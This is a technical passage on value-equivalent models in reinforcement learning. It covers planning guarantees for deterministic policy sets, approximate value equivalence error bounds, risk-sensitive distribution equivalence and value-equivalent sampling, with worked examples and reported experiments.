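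In this model, as in the model of the ring, wrong rewards compensate for wrong transitions. An agent that already knows the rewards has less freedom in choosing its model's transitions. In the ring, for example, A has a value of 5.263 and a reward of 1, so the discounted value of the next state must be 4.263. The next state therefore has a value of 4.737, so the agent must land in B.

Even when the rewards are known, matching value functions can leave some freedom in the model. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove this with a four-state construction in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. In one instance, an action from state 1 can lead back to state 1 or to one of three states where the agent stays forever, collecting a reward of 0, 1 or 2 at every step depending on the state.

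| | Back to state 1 | Pays 0 | Pays 1 | Pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The model moves probability from the two outer states to the middle one, which leaves the expected reward unchanged. Every policy therefore has the same value in the model as in the environment, for every discount factor. The three final states all have different values, so the model has the wrong probabilities for outcomes that matter to the agent, and only their average value is right.

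Using several reward functions does narrow down the transitions. Letcher and colleagues consider an agent that has value estimates for several known reward functions in the same environment. If the environment has finitely many states, exact values for as many reward functions as there are states almost always determine the transition probabilities. If the environment is also known to be deterministic, a single reward function is almost always enough. They then recovered the transitions almost perfectly from the value estimates of trained agents in three versions of a four-room grid. This required one goal in the deterministic version, four in a version with wind, and 20 in a version with random teleporting. Much of the freedom in M^∞(Π) thus comes from judging the model by one reward function, and a model chosen for that reward may be wrong for another.

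### Details on which no value depends

The errors so far were chosen to offset each other. A model can err much more freely about parts of the state that don't affect value. Suppose each state consists of two variables, x and y, and the value of every policy in Π depends only on x. Grimm and colleagues prove that M^∞(Π) is then strictly larger than the order-one class for Π and all functions, provided that y can take more than one value and the agent can represent every model.

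To see why, suppose the two-state example also has a light that is red or green with equal probability at each step, and that doesn't affect rewards or the chance of returning to "open". Let Π contain "always finish", "always continue" and the policy that flips a coin between them. None of these policies depends on the light, so their values don't either. Now suppose a model is correct except that its light always turns green. Updating one of these value functions with the model still gives the right result, because the next states have the same values whether the light is red or green. This would be true whatever rule the light followed in the model.

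Order-one equivalence for all functions rules this model out, because the function that is 1 when the light is red and 0 when it is green has an expected next value of 0 in the model and 0.5 in the environment. The proof uses one such model for each value of y, and at most one of them can pass this kind of test. If y is the background of an image and there are a thousand possible backgrounds, M^∞(Π) therefore contains at least a thousand models, each of which always shows a different background.

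The condition that every policy in Π has a value independent of y can fail when a policy responds to the light, even though the light has nothing to do with the task. One such policy finishes when the light is red and continues when it is green. Its value at "open" with a green light solves x = 0.8 + 0.45 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5x), which gives about 1.323. In the model whose light always turns green, the policy always continues and its value is 1.455. The model is therefore not proper value equivalent for any Π that includes this policy, such as the set of all policies or the set of all deterministic policies.

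State abstraction instead handles irrelevant detail by merging states that the agent doesn't need to tell apart. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a strict version, bisimulation, in which two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. "Open" with a red light and "open" with a green light are bisimilar. Value-based abstraction requires only that the merged states have equal values. At γ = 0.9, a state that pays 1 once and then nothing has the same value as a state that pays 0.1 forever, but the two are not bisimilar. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in the immediate reward and in what follows that cancel when added together. Proper value equivalence permits the same kind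 of cancellation, but it compares two models over the same states, whereas both forms of abstraction compare states within one environment. The ring shows that these are separate questions, because A and B have different values and so can't be merged, yet a second model has the same value function. Grimm and colleagues place bisimulation in the study of representations and proper value equivalence in the study of models for a representation that the agent already has.

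### How far apart trained models end up

Grimm and colleagues tested how the size of the class depends on k by training many models from random starting points and measuring how far apart they ended up. They used a four-room grid with 104 squares, larger than the one they used in 2020. The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Entering the upper-right square gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0.

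The experiment covered k = 1, 30, 40, 50, 60 and ∞, with 120 models for each. The training data for each k came from 100,000 pairs of a random policy and a random function, and about half the policies were deterministic. For finite k, training reduced the squared difference between the results of k updates in the model and k updates in the environment. For k = ∞, training used the single-update test on each policy's true value function. Every run lasted 500,000 iterations.

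A model of this grid is a list of 43,680 numbers (416 rewards and 43,264 transition probabilities). To compare the models, the experimenters projected these lists onto the two directions in which they varied most and measured the diameter of the resulting cloud of points. The diameter grew with k and was largest for proper value equivalence. The region occupied by models that were good for planning also grew.

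The result agrees with the theory, in which divisibility places the order-one class inside all the others, the order-30 class inside the order-60 class, and every class inside M^∞(Π). Divisibility does not relate orders 30, 40 and 50 to one another, so the growth across those three is an experimental finding. The plots show the models that training produced, which may lie outside the exact class. At γ = 0.9, replacing one of the random functions with another changes the result of 60 updates by less than 0.004. Training at high orders therefore barely penalizes a model for getting the agent's position after 60 steps wrong, and some of the spread may come from models that nearly match and have stopped improving.

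The experimenters also picked one of the trained PVE models at random and, following the policy that is optimal in the real grid, sampled 5,000 paths of 30 steps in the model and in the environment. Each move in the environment takes the agent to a neighbouring square in one of the four directions or leaves it in place, but many moves in the model were diagonal. The models started from random transition tables, in which any square could lead to any other, and training on value functions corrects an impossible move only if it makes some value wrong. A diagonal move towards the goal can remain if the model offsets its effect on the values, for example with a greater chance of standing still.

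## Which policies the set must contain for good planning

Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives every policy its true value function, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. They then show that it is enough for the model to give correct values for all deterministic policies. A model may therefore be a sound basis for planning even if it lets the agent make moves that the real environment doesn't allow, such as moving diagonally through a grid.

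### The guarantee and its proof

Let Π_det be the set of all deterministic policies. Then M^∞(Π_det) is the set of models that give every deterministic policy its true value function. The proof has four premises.

1. In any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy has the highest value in every state at once. Call the environment's best policy π*.
2. A model is itself a Markov decision process, so it also has a best deterministic policy. Call it π̃*.
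3. The model belongs to M^∞(Π_det), so both policies have their true values in it: ṽ_π* = v_π* and ṽ_π̃* = v_π̃*.
4. In the model, π̃* is at least as good as any other policy, so ṽ_π̃* ≥ ṽ_π* in every state.

Substituting the true values into the last line gives v_π̃* ≥ v_π* in every state. No policy has a higher value than π* in the environment, so the two values are equal and π̃* is optimal in the environment too.

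Grimm and colleagues write out the proof for a deterministic π̃*, but a stochastic policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. It can randomise only among actions that tie for best in the model, and a deterministic policy that picks any of these actions is also optimal in the model. By the proof, all these deterministic policies are optimal in the environment, so the actions tie for best there too.

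The proof uses correct values for only two policies, the environment's best and the model's best. Even for these, exact equality is more than it needs. The argument still works if the model does not undervalue π* and does not overvalue π̃*. But the designer does not know π* in advance, and π̃* differs from one model to another. Requiring correct values for every deterministic policy covers both, whichever they turn out to be. (*Approximate Value Equivalence* deals with values that are only nearly correct.)

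### What smaller sets permit

In the two-state example, the only deterministic choice that matters is between "always finish" and "always continue". For each choice of Π, the table gives a model that passes the test.

| Policies in Π | Finishing in the model | Continuing in the model | Agent's plan | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "always finish" | pays 1 and ends | pays 0 and ends | finish | 0.455 |
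| "always continue" | pays 2 and ends | as in the environment | finish | 0.455 |
| both (Π_det) | pays 1 and ends | pays 1.455 and ends | continue | 0 |

If Π contains only "always finish", the model can predict anything about continuing. If it predicts that continuing gives no reward, an agent that plans with it finishes at once and gets 1 instead of 1.455. Including only the optimal policy, "always continue", does not help, because a model can be exactly right about that policy and still exaggerate the reward for finishing. The agent then loses the same amount.

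As the previous section showed, the model in which continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode passes when both policies are in the set. This model has no dynamics, since every action leads to "end", yet an agent that plans with it makes the optimal choice, which is to continue. The dynamics can disappear completely only because "open" is the only state where the choice matters. If there were several such states, a policy's value in one could depend on what it does in the others, and a model in which every action ended the episode could not reproduce that dependence.

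The same model gives the coin flip a value of 1.227 instead of 1.161. The value 1.227 is the average for a single flip, because the model has no second flip. For an agent that continues with probability c, the model gives a value of 1 + 0.455c, which is correct at c = 0 and c = 1 but up to 0.067 too high in between. The error doesn't harm planning, because no stochastic policy can beat the best deterministic one in either the model or the environment.

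### Deterministic policies against all policies

Leaving the stochastic policies out of the set can therefore enlarge the class without weakening the guarantee. Grimm and colleagues prove this with an example that has three states and two actions, left and right. Their model differs from the environment only in what happens when the agent goes right from state 2. Here is a version with specific transitions, in which every reward is 0 except the one shown:

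| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pays 1 and stays in 1 | leads to 2 |
| 2 | leads to 1 | leads to 3 in the environment, stays in 2 in the model |
| 3 | leads to 2 | stays in 3 |

A deterministic policy that goes left in state 2 never uses the faulty transition. One that goes right in state 2 can never get from there to state 1, the only source of reward, so states 2 and 3 have value 0 under it in both the model and the environment. All eight deterministic policies therefore have the correct values in the model. But a policy that flips a coin in every state can go right from state 2 and still reach state 1 later, and how long this takes depends on where "right" leads. At γ = 0.9, the value of state 1 under this policy is about 2.18 in the environment and 2.75 in the model.

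The rewards in this model are all correct, unlike those in the two-state model that gives a reward of 1.455 for continuing. One wrong transition is enough to separate the two classes.

Order-one value equivalence does not have this gap, because a model that passes its test for one policy per action also passes it for every stochastic policy.

### Whether a smaller set would do

Grimm and colleagues argue that M^∞(Π_det) is the largest value-equivalence class that guarantees optimal planning "in the absence of additional information about the environment or the agent". They remove one deterministic policy π from the set and consider any model that gives the correct values for the rest. The model's value for π may be wrong. If π is the environment's only optimal policy and some other policy comes out best in the model, the agent plans badly. In the two-state example, this happens when "always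 continue" is missing. Removing a policy that is not optimal can harm planning just as much, as happens when "always finish" is missing.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), a study of the game-playing program's learned model, repeats the claim without the qualifier. The qualifier is essential because in some environments the set doesn't need to contain even the optimal policy. Suppose an agent in state A can take a reward of 1 or 2 and end the episode, or move to state B for no reward. In B it can take 1, 2 or 3 and end the episode. At γ = 0.9, moving to B and taking 3 is worth 2.7 from A, and this is the only one of the nine deterministic policies that is optimal.

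A model that gives the correct values for the other eight policies must also give the correct values for the optimal policy. If it gives the correct values for moving on and then taking 1 or 2, it must have the correct reward and transition for moving on. If it gives the correct values for the two policies that end the episode in A but would take 3 in B, it must assign a value of 3 to taking 3 in B, whatever A is worth. Removing the optimal policy from the set therefore leaves the class of models unchanged, and the guarantee still holds.

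A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot count on this. Consider a combination lock with three digits, each entered in its own state. A correct digit leads to the next state, a wrong one ends the episode, and the third correct digit earns a reward of 1. One of the wrong first digits earns 0.1. Only one of the 1,000 deterministic policies opens the lock from the start, and its value there is 0.81. A model in which the correct first digit ends the episode gives the other 999 policies their true values, because none of them opens the lock from the start. An agent that plans with this model gets only 0.1. Any of the 1,000 policies could be the one that opens the lock, so a designer who doesn't know the combination can't leave any of them out of the set.

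"Largest" also applies only to classes that require a model to match values, which optimal planning does not require. In the two-state example, a model that is right about continuing but gives a reward of 0 for finishing lies outside M^∞(Π_det), yet the agent still makes the right choice.

### What prior knowledge changes

A designer who knows something about the optimal policy can make the set much smaller. Suppose a machine has 100 levels of wear, and at each level its operator can replace it or keep it running. This allows 2^100 deterministic policies, about 10^30. If the designer knows that the best policy is to replace the machine once wear reaches some threshold, only 101 candidates remain, including never replacing it. A model that gives these 101 policies their true values ranks them correctly, so an agent that uses the model to pick the best one acts optimally.

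The agent must then plan only over the same 101 candidates. Ordinary value iteration considers every action in every state, so it can return a policy that is outside the set and whose value the model overestimates. Finishing for a reward of 2 that existed only in the model was this kind of mistake.

Knowledge about the agent can help in a similar way. In 2020, Grimm and colleagues proposed fitting the model to the policies that an agent of limited capacity can represent. If the model gives the correct value for each of these policies, the agent can find the best one for a given starting state. How good that policy is depends on which policies the agent can represent.

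### The experiment with limited capacity

An agent that can represent the true model does not plan better with the extra models in M^∞(Π_det), because the true model belongs to both classes. The extra models matter when the agent can represent only some models, since a larger class is more likely to include one of them. Grimm and colleagues tested this on their four-room grid of 104 squares by restricting the rank of the transition tables, as they had in 2020. The ranks ran from 20 to 104. At rank 20, a model has 4,160 table entries per action, compared with 10,816 in a full table.

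The grid has 4^104 deterministic policies, about 4 × 10^62, so the experimenters had to train on a sample. They ran policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, in the true environment. Each run began with a random policy and ended when it reached an optimal one. To get more varied policies, they improved the policy in only a random 10% of the states at each step. After collecting 1,000 policies, they made 100 variants of each by changing its behavior in a random 10% of the states. In a changed state, a variant for Π_det always took one randomly chosen action, while a variant for Π_all picked among the four actions with equal probability. Training lasted a million iterations, with ten runs for each setting.

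As the rank fell, the models trained on deterministic policies produced better plans than those trained on stochastic ones. The paper shows the size of the advantage only in a plot.

The result fits the theory but has another possible explanation. In the theory, Π_all contains Π_det, so its class of models is smaller because the models must meet more requirements. In the experiment, both samples contained 100,000 policies, and the stochastic sample did not include the deterministic one. The models trained on deterministic policies may have done better because the planning task is also to choose among deterministic policies. Both samples also relied on information that a learning agent would lack, since policy iteration in the real grid leads to the optimal policy and the variants stay close to the policies it produces along the way.

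### "Optimal" means best on average

A run's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, and a value function gives only the average return. Two policies with the same average can carry very different risks.

If the rewards in the two-state example are fixed amounts, an agent that always continues has a 0.5 probability of getting only 0.8, because its first attempt to continue may lead to "end". It gets 1.52 a quarter of the time and more in the remaining quarter. An agent that always finishes gets 1 every time. A cautious designer might judge policies by the average of the worst half of their outcomes, which is 1 for finishing and 0.8 for continuing. However, in the model where continuing ends the episode, it always gives 1.455. An agent that plans with this model therefore continues no matter how cautious it is, even though finishing is better by the designer's standard.

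The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. Level 0.5 averages the worst half, level 1 is the ordinary average, and lower levels are more cautious. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that proper value equivalence, even for all policies, guarantees optimal planning only for risk measures that depend on the average alone and increase with it.

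The proof supposes that a measure ranks one distribution of returns above another with the same average. It uses a problem with one state and γ = 0, in which the two distributions are the rewards of two actions. A model that replaces each distribution with its average is proper value equivalent, but the actions tie in the model, so the agent may pick the worse one, though it could still pick the better one by chance. In the two-state example, the worse policy scores strictly higher in the model, so the agent picks it.

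Kastner and colleagues also show that more cautious agents can lose more. In another problem with one state and γ = 0.5, action a has a return of exactly 0, while action b is a fair gamble at every step, with a return spread evenly between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give a reward of 0 is proper value equivalent. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of b, it loses 1 as measured by CVaR at level 0.5, which averages the worst half of the returns, from −2 to 0. At the more cautious level of 0.1, it loses 1.8.

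In the first version of the paper, Kastner and colleagues prove a general result for risk measures that average outcomes using weights that never increase from the worst outcome to the best. If such a measure gives no weight to the best fraction ε of outcomes, and rewards never exceed R_max in size, there is a problem in which the agent loses at least ε × R_max/(1 − γ) from every state. For CVaR at level τ, ε is 1 − τ.

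A later version by Kastner and colleagues allows those outcomes a weight of up to δ, on a scale where the ordinary average gives every outcome a weight of 1. Its formula for the loss, ε(1 − δ(1 − ε)) × R_max/(1 − γ), is too high. At δ = 1, which includes the ordinary average, the formula gives a loss of ε² × R_max/(1 − γ), contradicting the guarantee proved by Grimm and colleagues. The error arises because the derivation allows the weights to add up to more than 1. Correcting it changes the factor ε(1 − δ(1 − ε)) to ε(1 − δ), which gives no loss for the ordinary average and agrees with the first version when δ = 0.

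### Matching the distribution of returns

Kastner and colleagues respond with a stronger requirement, proper distribution equivalence. A model meets it for Π if, from every state, each policy in Π has the same distribution of returns in the model as in the environment. If the model meets it for all policies, then for every risk measure, a policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The proof follows the same steps as the one for values, with the risk measure of the return in place of its average.

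For this theorem, the set must contain all policies, whereas the guarantee for averages needs only the deterministic ones. For averages, some deterministic policy is always among the best, but this need not be true of other measures. A best stationary policy may not exist, and a policy that takes the past into account can sometimes beat every stationary one. For these cases, Kastner and colleagues prove the weaker result that if one stationary policy is at least as good as another from every state in the model, the same is true in the environment.

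A computer generally can't store a distribution of returns exactly, so one proposal is to match a few of its statistics. If the only statistic is the mean, the requirement reduces to proper value equivalence. If a model matches the mean and variance for every policy, the agent can plan optimally for any weighted sum of the two, such as the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In the two-state example, the return from always continuing has a variance of about 0.72. In the model that gives a reward of 1.455 and ends, the variance is 0, so that model no longer passes when the variance must also match.

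### Experiments with risk-sensitive planning

The experiments used CVaR, which the mean and variance do not determine, so they went beyond what the theorem covers. Kastner and colleagues began with three small environments:

| Environment | Movement | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with risky squares | 20% chance of a random direction | 1 at the goal; on risky squares, a small gain for an intended move and a large loss for a random one |
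| Windy cliffs | 1/3 chance of a random direction | 1 at the goal, −1 for falling off |
| Frozen lake, 8 by 8 | 1/3 chance each of the intended direction and the two beside it | 1 at the goal, −1 for a hole |

The experiments compared three ways of training a model: maximum likelihood, proper value equivalence, and matching the first two moments of the return, which fix its mean and variance. In each environment, 20 models were trained each way and used to plan for CVaR at level 0.5, and the resulting policies were measured over 1,000 runs per model. The models that matched two moments gave better results than the proper value equivalent ones in all three environments. For example, the risky squares have a slightly positive average reward, so they look worth crossing to an agent whose model preserves only averages.

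The other task was deciding when to exercise a stock option. The agent trained on simulated prices and was evaluated on real prices of ten Dow Jones stocks from 2016 to 2019. Kastner and colleagues added a learned model to an existing model-free algorithm for CVaR. After 10,000 interactions, over ten runs, the version whose model matched statistics of the return distribution did significantly better than the original algorithm at CVaR levels below about 0.8. With the same number of interactions, a version with a proper value equivalent model did poorly at low levels. Matching return statistics had a larger advantage over a maximum-likelihood model when the state included six irrelevant variables than when it included two.

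Kastner and colleagues' theorems assume that the model is right about every policy, but in the small environments they trained the two-moment models on 1,000 randomly drawn policies. They leave open how much of the guarantee still holds with such a sample, and whether another way of choosing the policies would work better than drawing them at random.

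## Approximate value equivalence and its error bounds

A trained model almost never gives a policy exactly its true value, so the guarantee for M^∞(Π_det) rarely applies directly. Grimm and colleagues warned in 2020 that in general no model available to the agent will satisfy every value equivalence requirement exactly. *Approximate Value Equivalence* allows each requirement an error of up to ε and bounds how much an agent can lose by planning with the resulting model.

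### Classes with a tolerance

Approximate value equivalence (AVE) replaces the equations in the earlier definitions with limits on the error:

M^k(Π, V; ε) = the models for which T̃_π^k v is within ε of T_π^k v in every state, for every π in Π and v in V

M^∞(Π; ε) = the models for which ṽ_π is within ε of v_π in every state, for every π in Π

The limit ε applies to the error at the worst state, not to the average error over states. When ε = 0, the approximate classes are the same as the exact ones. Raising ε, or removing policies or functions, can add models to a class but never remove them.

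In the two-state example, a model that is correct except for a return probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gives "always finish" the correct value and "always continue" a value of 1.25 instead of 1.455. The model therefore belongs to M^∞(Π_det; ε) for any ε of at least 0.205.

A tolerance also lets us compare otherwise unrelated classes, because any class fits inside any other if the other's tolerance is large enough. Grimm and colleagues call the smallest sufficient tolerance the minimum tolerated error. For example, let Π contain only "always continue" and V only the function that is 1 at "open". The models that match the environment's update exactly are those in which the reward plus 0.9 times the return probability is 1.25. The value they give to "always continue" ranges from 1.25, if the agent never returns to "open", to 3.5, if it always does. The true value is 1.455, so the class fits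 inside M^∞(Π; ε) only if ε is at least about 2.05, which is the minimum tolerated error. A model can therefore match the update exactly on one function and still be wrong about the policy's value by about 2.05.

### Why planning loses at most 2ε

Let π* be the environment's best policy and π̃* the model's best policy, and suppose that the model's values for both are within ε of the truth. Then, in every state,

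v_π* ≤ ṽ_π* + ε

ṽ_π* + ε ≤ ṽ_π̃* + ε

ṽ_π̃* + ε ≤ v_π̃* + 2ε

The first and third lines follow from the tolerance, and the second holds because no policy beats π̃* in the model. An agent that follows π̃* therefore loses at most 2ε compared with an optimal policy. For a model from another AVE class, the same argument works with the minimum tolerated error in place of ε.

The factor of 2 cannot be reduced in general, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue a worse one. In one model of the two-state example, finishing gives a reward of 1.23, continuing gives 1.22, and both lead to "end". The errors in the two policies' values are 0.23 and 0.235, so the bound is twice the larger error, or 0.47. The agent chooses to finish, which gives it 0.455 less than the best policy would.

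Small errors may cause no loss. The values of the two deterministic policies differ by 0.455 at "open", so a model that estimates both values to within 0.227 must rank the policies correctly. The model with a return probability of 0.4 meets this condition. With a return probability of 0.1, the error is 0.576 and the bound allows a loss of 1.15, though the actual loss is again 0.455.

The 2ε bound holds if the agent finds the model's best policy. If its planner stops at a policy up to δ worse in the model, the bound becomes 2ε + δ. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves a related theorem for agents that predict whole sequences of interaction. Its bound includes such a planning error and terms for how well the behaviour behind the predictions covers the policies the agent compares.

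### From accurate updates to accurate values

Training usually controls the error in Bellman updates, but the 2ε bound is about errors in value functions. Grimm and colleagues connect the two errors in three steps.

Begin with a model whose k updates under π, applied to the true value function v_π, give a result within ε of the truth. Let e be the largest error in the model's own value function ṽ_π. The model's k updates leave ṽ_π unchanged, and they shrink the difference between ṽ_π and v_π to at most γ^k e. They also move v_π by at most ε, since the environment's updates would not move it at all. So e ≤ γ^k e + ε, which gives

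e ≤ ε / (1 − γ^k)

At k = 1, an error in the update can grow tenfold when γ = 0.9 and a hundredfold when γ = 0.99. As k increases, this maximum growth factor falls towards 1.

This step requires the model to be accurate on v_π, but V may not contain v_π. If v_π is a combination of functions in V with coefficients that sum to 1, the errors combine with the same coefficients. The error on v_π is then at most cε, where c is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A weighted average has c = 1, so the bound stays at ε, while coefficients of 3 and −2 raise it to 5ε.

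Some value functions may not be combinations of this kind, and for these Grimm and colleagues use a distance between sets of functions. The distance β(V ‖ V′) is the largest gap between any function in V′ and its closest function in V, where the gap between two functions is measured at the state where they differ most. Replacing a function by one that is β away changes the result of k updates by at most γ^k β in each of the environment and the model, which raises the error by up to 2γ^k β. The measure isn't symmetric. Adding functions to V never increases β, and adding functions to V′ never decreases it.

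Together these steps give the general bound for a model in M^k(Π, V; ε), where Π contains all policies:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ^k) × min over c ≥ 1 of ( cε + 2γ^k β_c )

Here β_c is the distance from the value functions to the nearest combinations of V whose coefficients have a total size of at most c. The bound holds for every c, so the designer doesn't have to choose one and can take the smallest bound. A larger c increases the contribution of the error ε but brings the combinations closer to the value functions.

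In the two-state example, let V contain the zero function and the function that is 1 at "open", and suppose ε = 0.01. Weighted averages of the two reach at most 1 at "open", while the value of "always continue" is 1.455. With c = 1, the distance is therefore 0.455 and the bound is 16.6, which is too large to be useful. Taking 1.455 times the second function minus 0.455 times the zero function gives the right value exactly. This combination has c = 1.91 and distance 0, which lowers the bound to 0.38. Finishing would lose 0.455, which exceeds this bound, so an agent that plans with any such model must continue.

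Even 0.38 is a loose bound. It allows each value to be off by 0.19, but if "end" is known to be worth nothing, a direct calculation shows that the value of "always continue" can be off by at most about 0.036. The general formula gives a larger bound because it allows the error to recur at every future step, while an agent in this example is back in "open" only about half the time.

*Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation* (2021) uses bounds of this type to argue for training models on Bellman updates. The bound on the error in the optimal action values scales with 1/(1 − γ) for a model trained on Bellman updates and with 1/(1 − γ)² for a likelihood-trained one. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. But the first bound starts from an error in the update, which is already in units of value, while the second starts from errors in probabilities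 and rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, values at γ = 0.99 can reach 100, so moving 1% of the probability from the best state to the worst can change an update by almost 1. The error in the update therefore already includes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

### Planning with estimated value functions

A natural choice for V is the set of value functions themselves, but an agent can only estimate them. Suppose that each estimate is within ε_approx of the truth, and that the model's k updates are accurate to within ε on the estimates. The distance between the estimates and the true value functions is then at most ε_approx, and the general bound with c = 1 becomes

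loss ≤ 2(ε + 2γ^k ε_approx) / (1 − γ^k)

The table applies this formula with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1.

| Updates (k) | γ^k | Bound if the value functions are exact | Bound if ε_approx = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 20 | 218 |
| 5 | 0.951 | 4.1 | 42.9 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.51 | 3.6 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 100, so a bound of 218 guarantees nothing. Most of that bound comes from the estimates. A larger k lowers the bound because the estimates count for less after more steps and less error accumulates afterwards.

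The table holds ε fixed, but in practice ε changes with k. If the model's error on a policy's own value function is 0.1 after one update, it can reach 0.1 × (1 − 0.99^50)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 3.95 after 50. With exact value functions, putting 3.95 into the formula at k = 50 gives a bound of 20, the same as at k = 1. A higher order tightens the bound only if the model's errors accumulate more slowly than in this worst case. They may even cancel, as in the model of the ring, which fails at order one and is exact at order two. A designer therefore has to measure ε at each k being considered before using the formula to choose between them.

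### Few functions or many

The general bound is tighter when ε is small and combinations of the functions in V lie close to the value functions needed for planning. Adding functions to V brings their combinations closer to these value functions, but a model with limited capacity may then fit the functions in V less closely, increasing ε.

Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off in a grid of four rooms. They drew between 1 and 19 functions at random, giving each state an independent value between −10 and 10, and trained models to match the environment's updates of these functions. They limited each model's capacity by capping the rank of each action's transition table at values from 1 to 101. They then planned in each model and recorded the value of the resulting policy, averaged over all states and ten runs.

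When both the rank and the number of functions were low, some models trained on fewer functions planned better than models of the same rank trained on more. Linear algebra explains part of this. A rank-1 model predicts the same distribution of next states from every state, so it generally can't match even one random function. At rank R, the model's predictions are combinations of only R distributions, so it generally can't match more than R − 1 random functions exactly. With more functions than that, it has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others.

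The experiment shows that adding functions can make planning worse, but it is weak evidence about when this happens. The plot has no error bars, so differences between neighbouring settings may be noise. It shows the value of each policy but not the corresponding errors ε. Random functions are also an unusual choice for V. Neighbouring squares in such a grid have similar values under most policies, while a random function can jump from −10 to 10 between them. The best number of functions might be quite different if V contained estimated value functions instead.

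### Why a low training loss does not establish a small ε

The bounds take ε as given, but a designer sees only a training loss, which may be lowest for the wrong model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with value-aware losses that compare samples from a stochastic model with samples from the environment.

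Suppose that "continue" leads back to "open" with probability 0.6, and that V contains only the function that is 1 at "open". At each training step, the agent draws one next state from the model and one from the environment, and squares the difference between their values. If the model's return probability is q, the average loss is 0.4q + 0.6(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 1, so training favours a model in which the agent always returns. At the original probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.5 for every q, so training doesn't favour any value of q. This happens because the squared difference also penalises randomness in the model's own samples. Voelcker and colleagues subtract an estimate of this variance, which requires at least two samples from the model, and prove that the corrected loss is lowest for models with the right expected value.

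A loss is also an average over recorded data, whereas ε limits the error in every state. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of environment models written as computer programs, describes a model whose predictions matched the environment to within 10⁻⁹ wherever they were tested. An agent that planned with this model captured essentially none of the attainable return in the settings examined, because the program lacked a rule that the test data never involved. Reweighting the loss would not have helped, since the data contained no sign of the missing rule.

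Prediction error averaged over all parts of the state is an even poorer guide. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, but only six affect the task. They added noise to a perfect model to control which numbers it got wrong.

| Model | Total prediction error | Goal reached |
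|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 0.020 | 97% |
| Noise on irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 97% |
| Noise mainly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 37% |

The rank correlation between total error and success was −0.25 across 55 models, seven of them trained neural networks. The correlation between error on the relevant numbers alone and success was −0.84. This contrast was partly due to the planner, which scored predicted states with the exact optimal values and did not use the irrelevant numbers. The experimenters also knew which numbers mattered; they tried to estimate this from a learned model and failed. When they changed the task so that one of the previously irrelevant numbers determined which goal was safe, the ranking of the models reversed.

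Success in this grid stayed flat as the noise on the relevant numbers grew, then collapsed once the noise was large enough to make the planner look up the wrong square.

### The policies that the bound still requires

AVE lets the designer vary k, V and ε and still obtain a bound on the loss, but it allows less freedom in choosing the set of policies. Grimm and colleagues state the planning bound for arbitrary orders and sets of functions, with all policies in Π. The three-line argument needs fewer policies because it uses the tolerance only for π* and π̃*. Both must be in the set, and reducing ε cannot compensate for leaving either out.

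The theory uses β to measure distance between functions but has no corresponding measure for policies. If a value function is missing from V, the bound grows by an amount that depends on how far that function is from the ones V covers. For different sets of policies, Grimm and colleagues show only that one class fits inside another if the tolerance is large enough, and the necessary tolerance may be enormous. For example, if Π contains only "always continue" and the model may assign rewards of up to 100, the model's value for "always finish" can be off by 99 or more, even at ε = 0.

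At order one, even when errors are allowed, it is enough to test one policy per action, the policy that always takes that action. Averaging the updates of these policies cannot increase the error, so a model that is accurate to within ε for each of them is equally accurate for every policy. V must still suit the value functions of π* and π̃*. At higher orders, testing these policies is not enough, because the tests cover only sequences that repeat a single action.

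### Value-equivalent sampling

All of these bounds apply to a model that is already trained. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider an agent that is still exploring and must decide how much of the environment is worth learning. They use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how few bits are needed to describe something when a limited amount of error is allowed.

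They start from posterior sampling, in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible environments. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one environment and acts as if it were the true one. It then updates the distribution with what it has observed. Over time, such an agent tries to learn everything about its environment, including details that hardly affect its rewards.

Arumugam and Van Roy give an example that combines N separate decision problems into one. Each action applies to all of them at once, and the nth problem gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. They suggest that an agent could ignore all but the first few problems. But the sum of 1/n grows without limit, so the rest aren't necessarily negligible. With a million problems, the first thousand could together give a reward of up to about 7.5 per step, and the others up to 6.9. The example works if the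 maximum rewards shrink faster. If the maximum is 1/2ⁿ, all the problems after the tenth together add less than 0.001 per step.

Arumugam and Van Roy define the distortion of a simplified environment as the square of the largest difference between its Bellman updates and the original's, over all policies in Π, functions in V and states. A simplified environment with distortion at most D is order-one value equivalent to the original to within √D. The rate R(D) is the least information about the true environment that a simplified one can carry while keeping the expected distortion under the agent's beliefs at or below D.

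The algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, repeats these steps in every episode:

1. Find the rule for simplifying environments that keeps the least information while holding the expected distortion to D, given the agent's current beliefs.
2. Draw a possible environment from those beliefs.
3. Apply the rule to get a simplified version of it.
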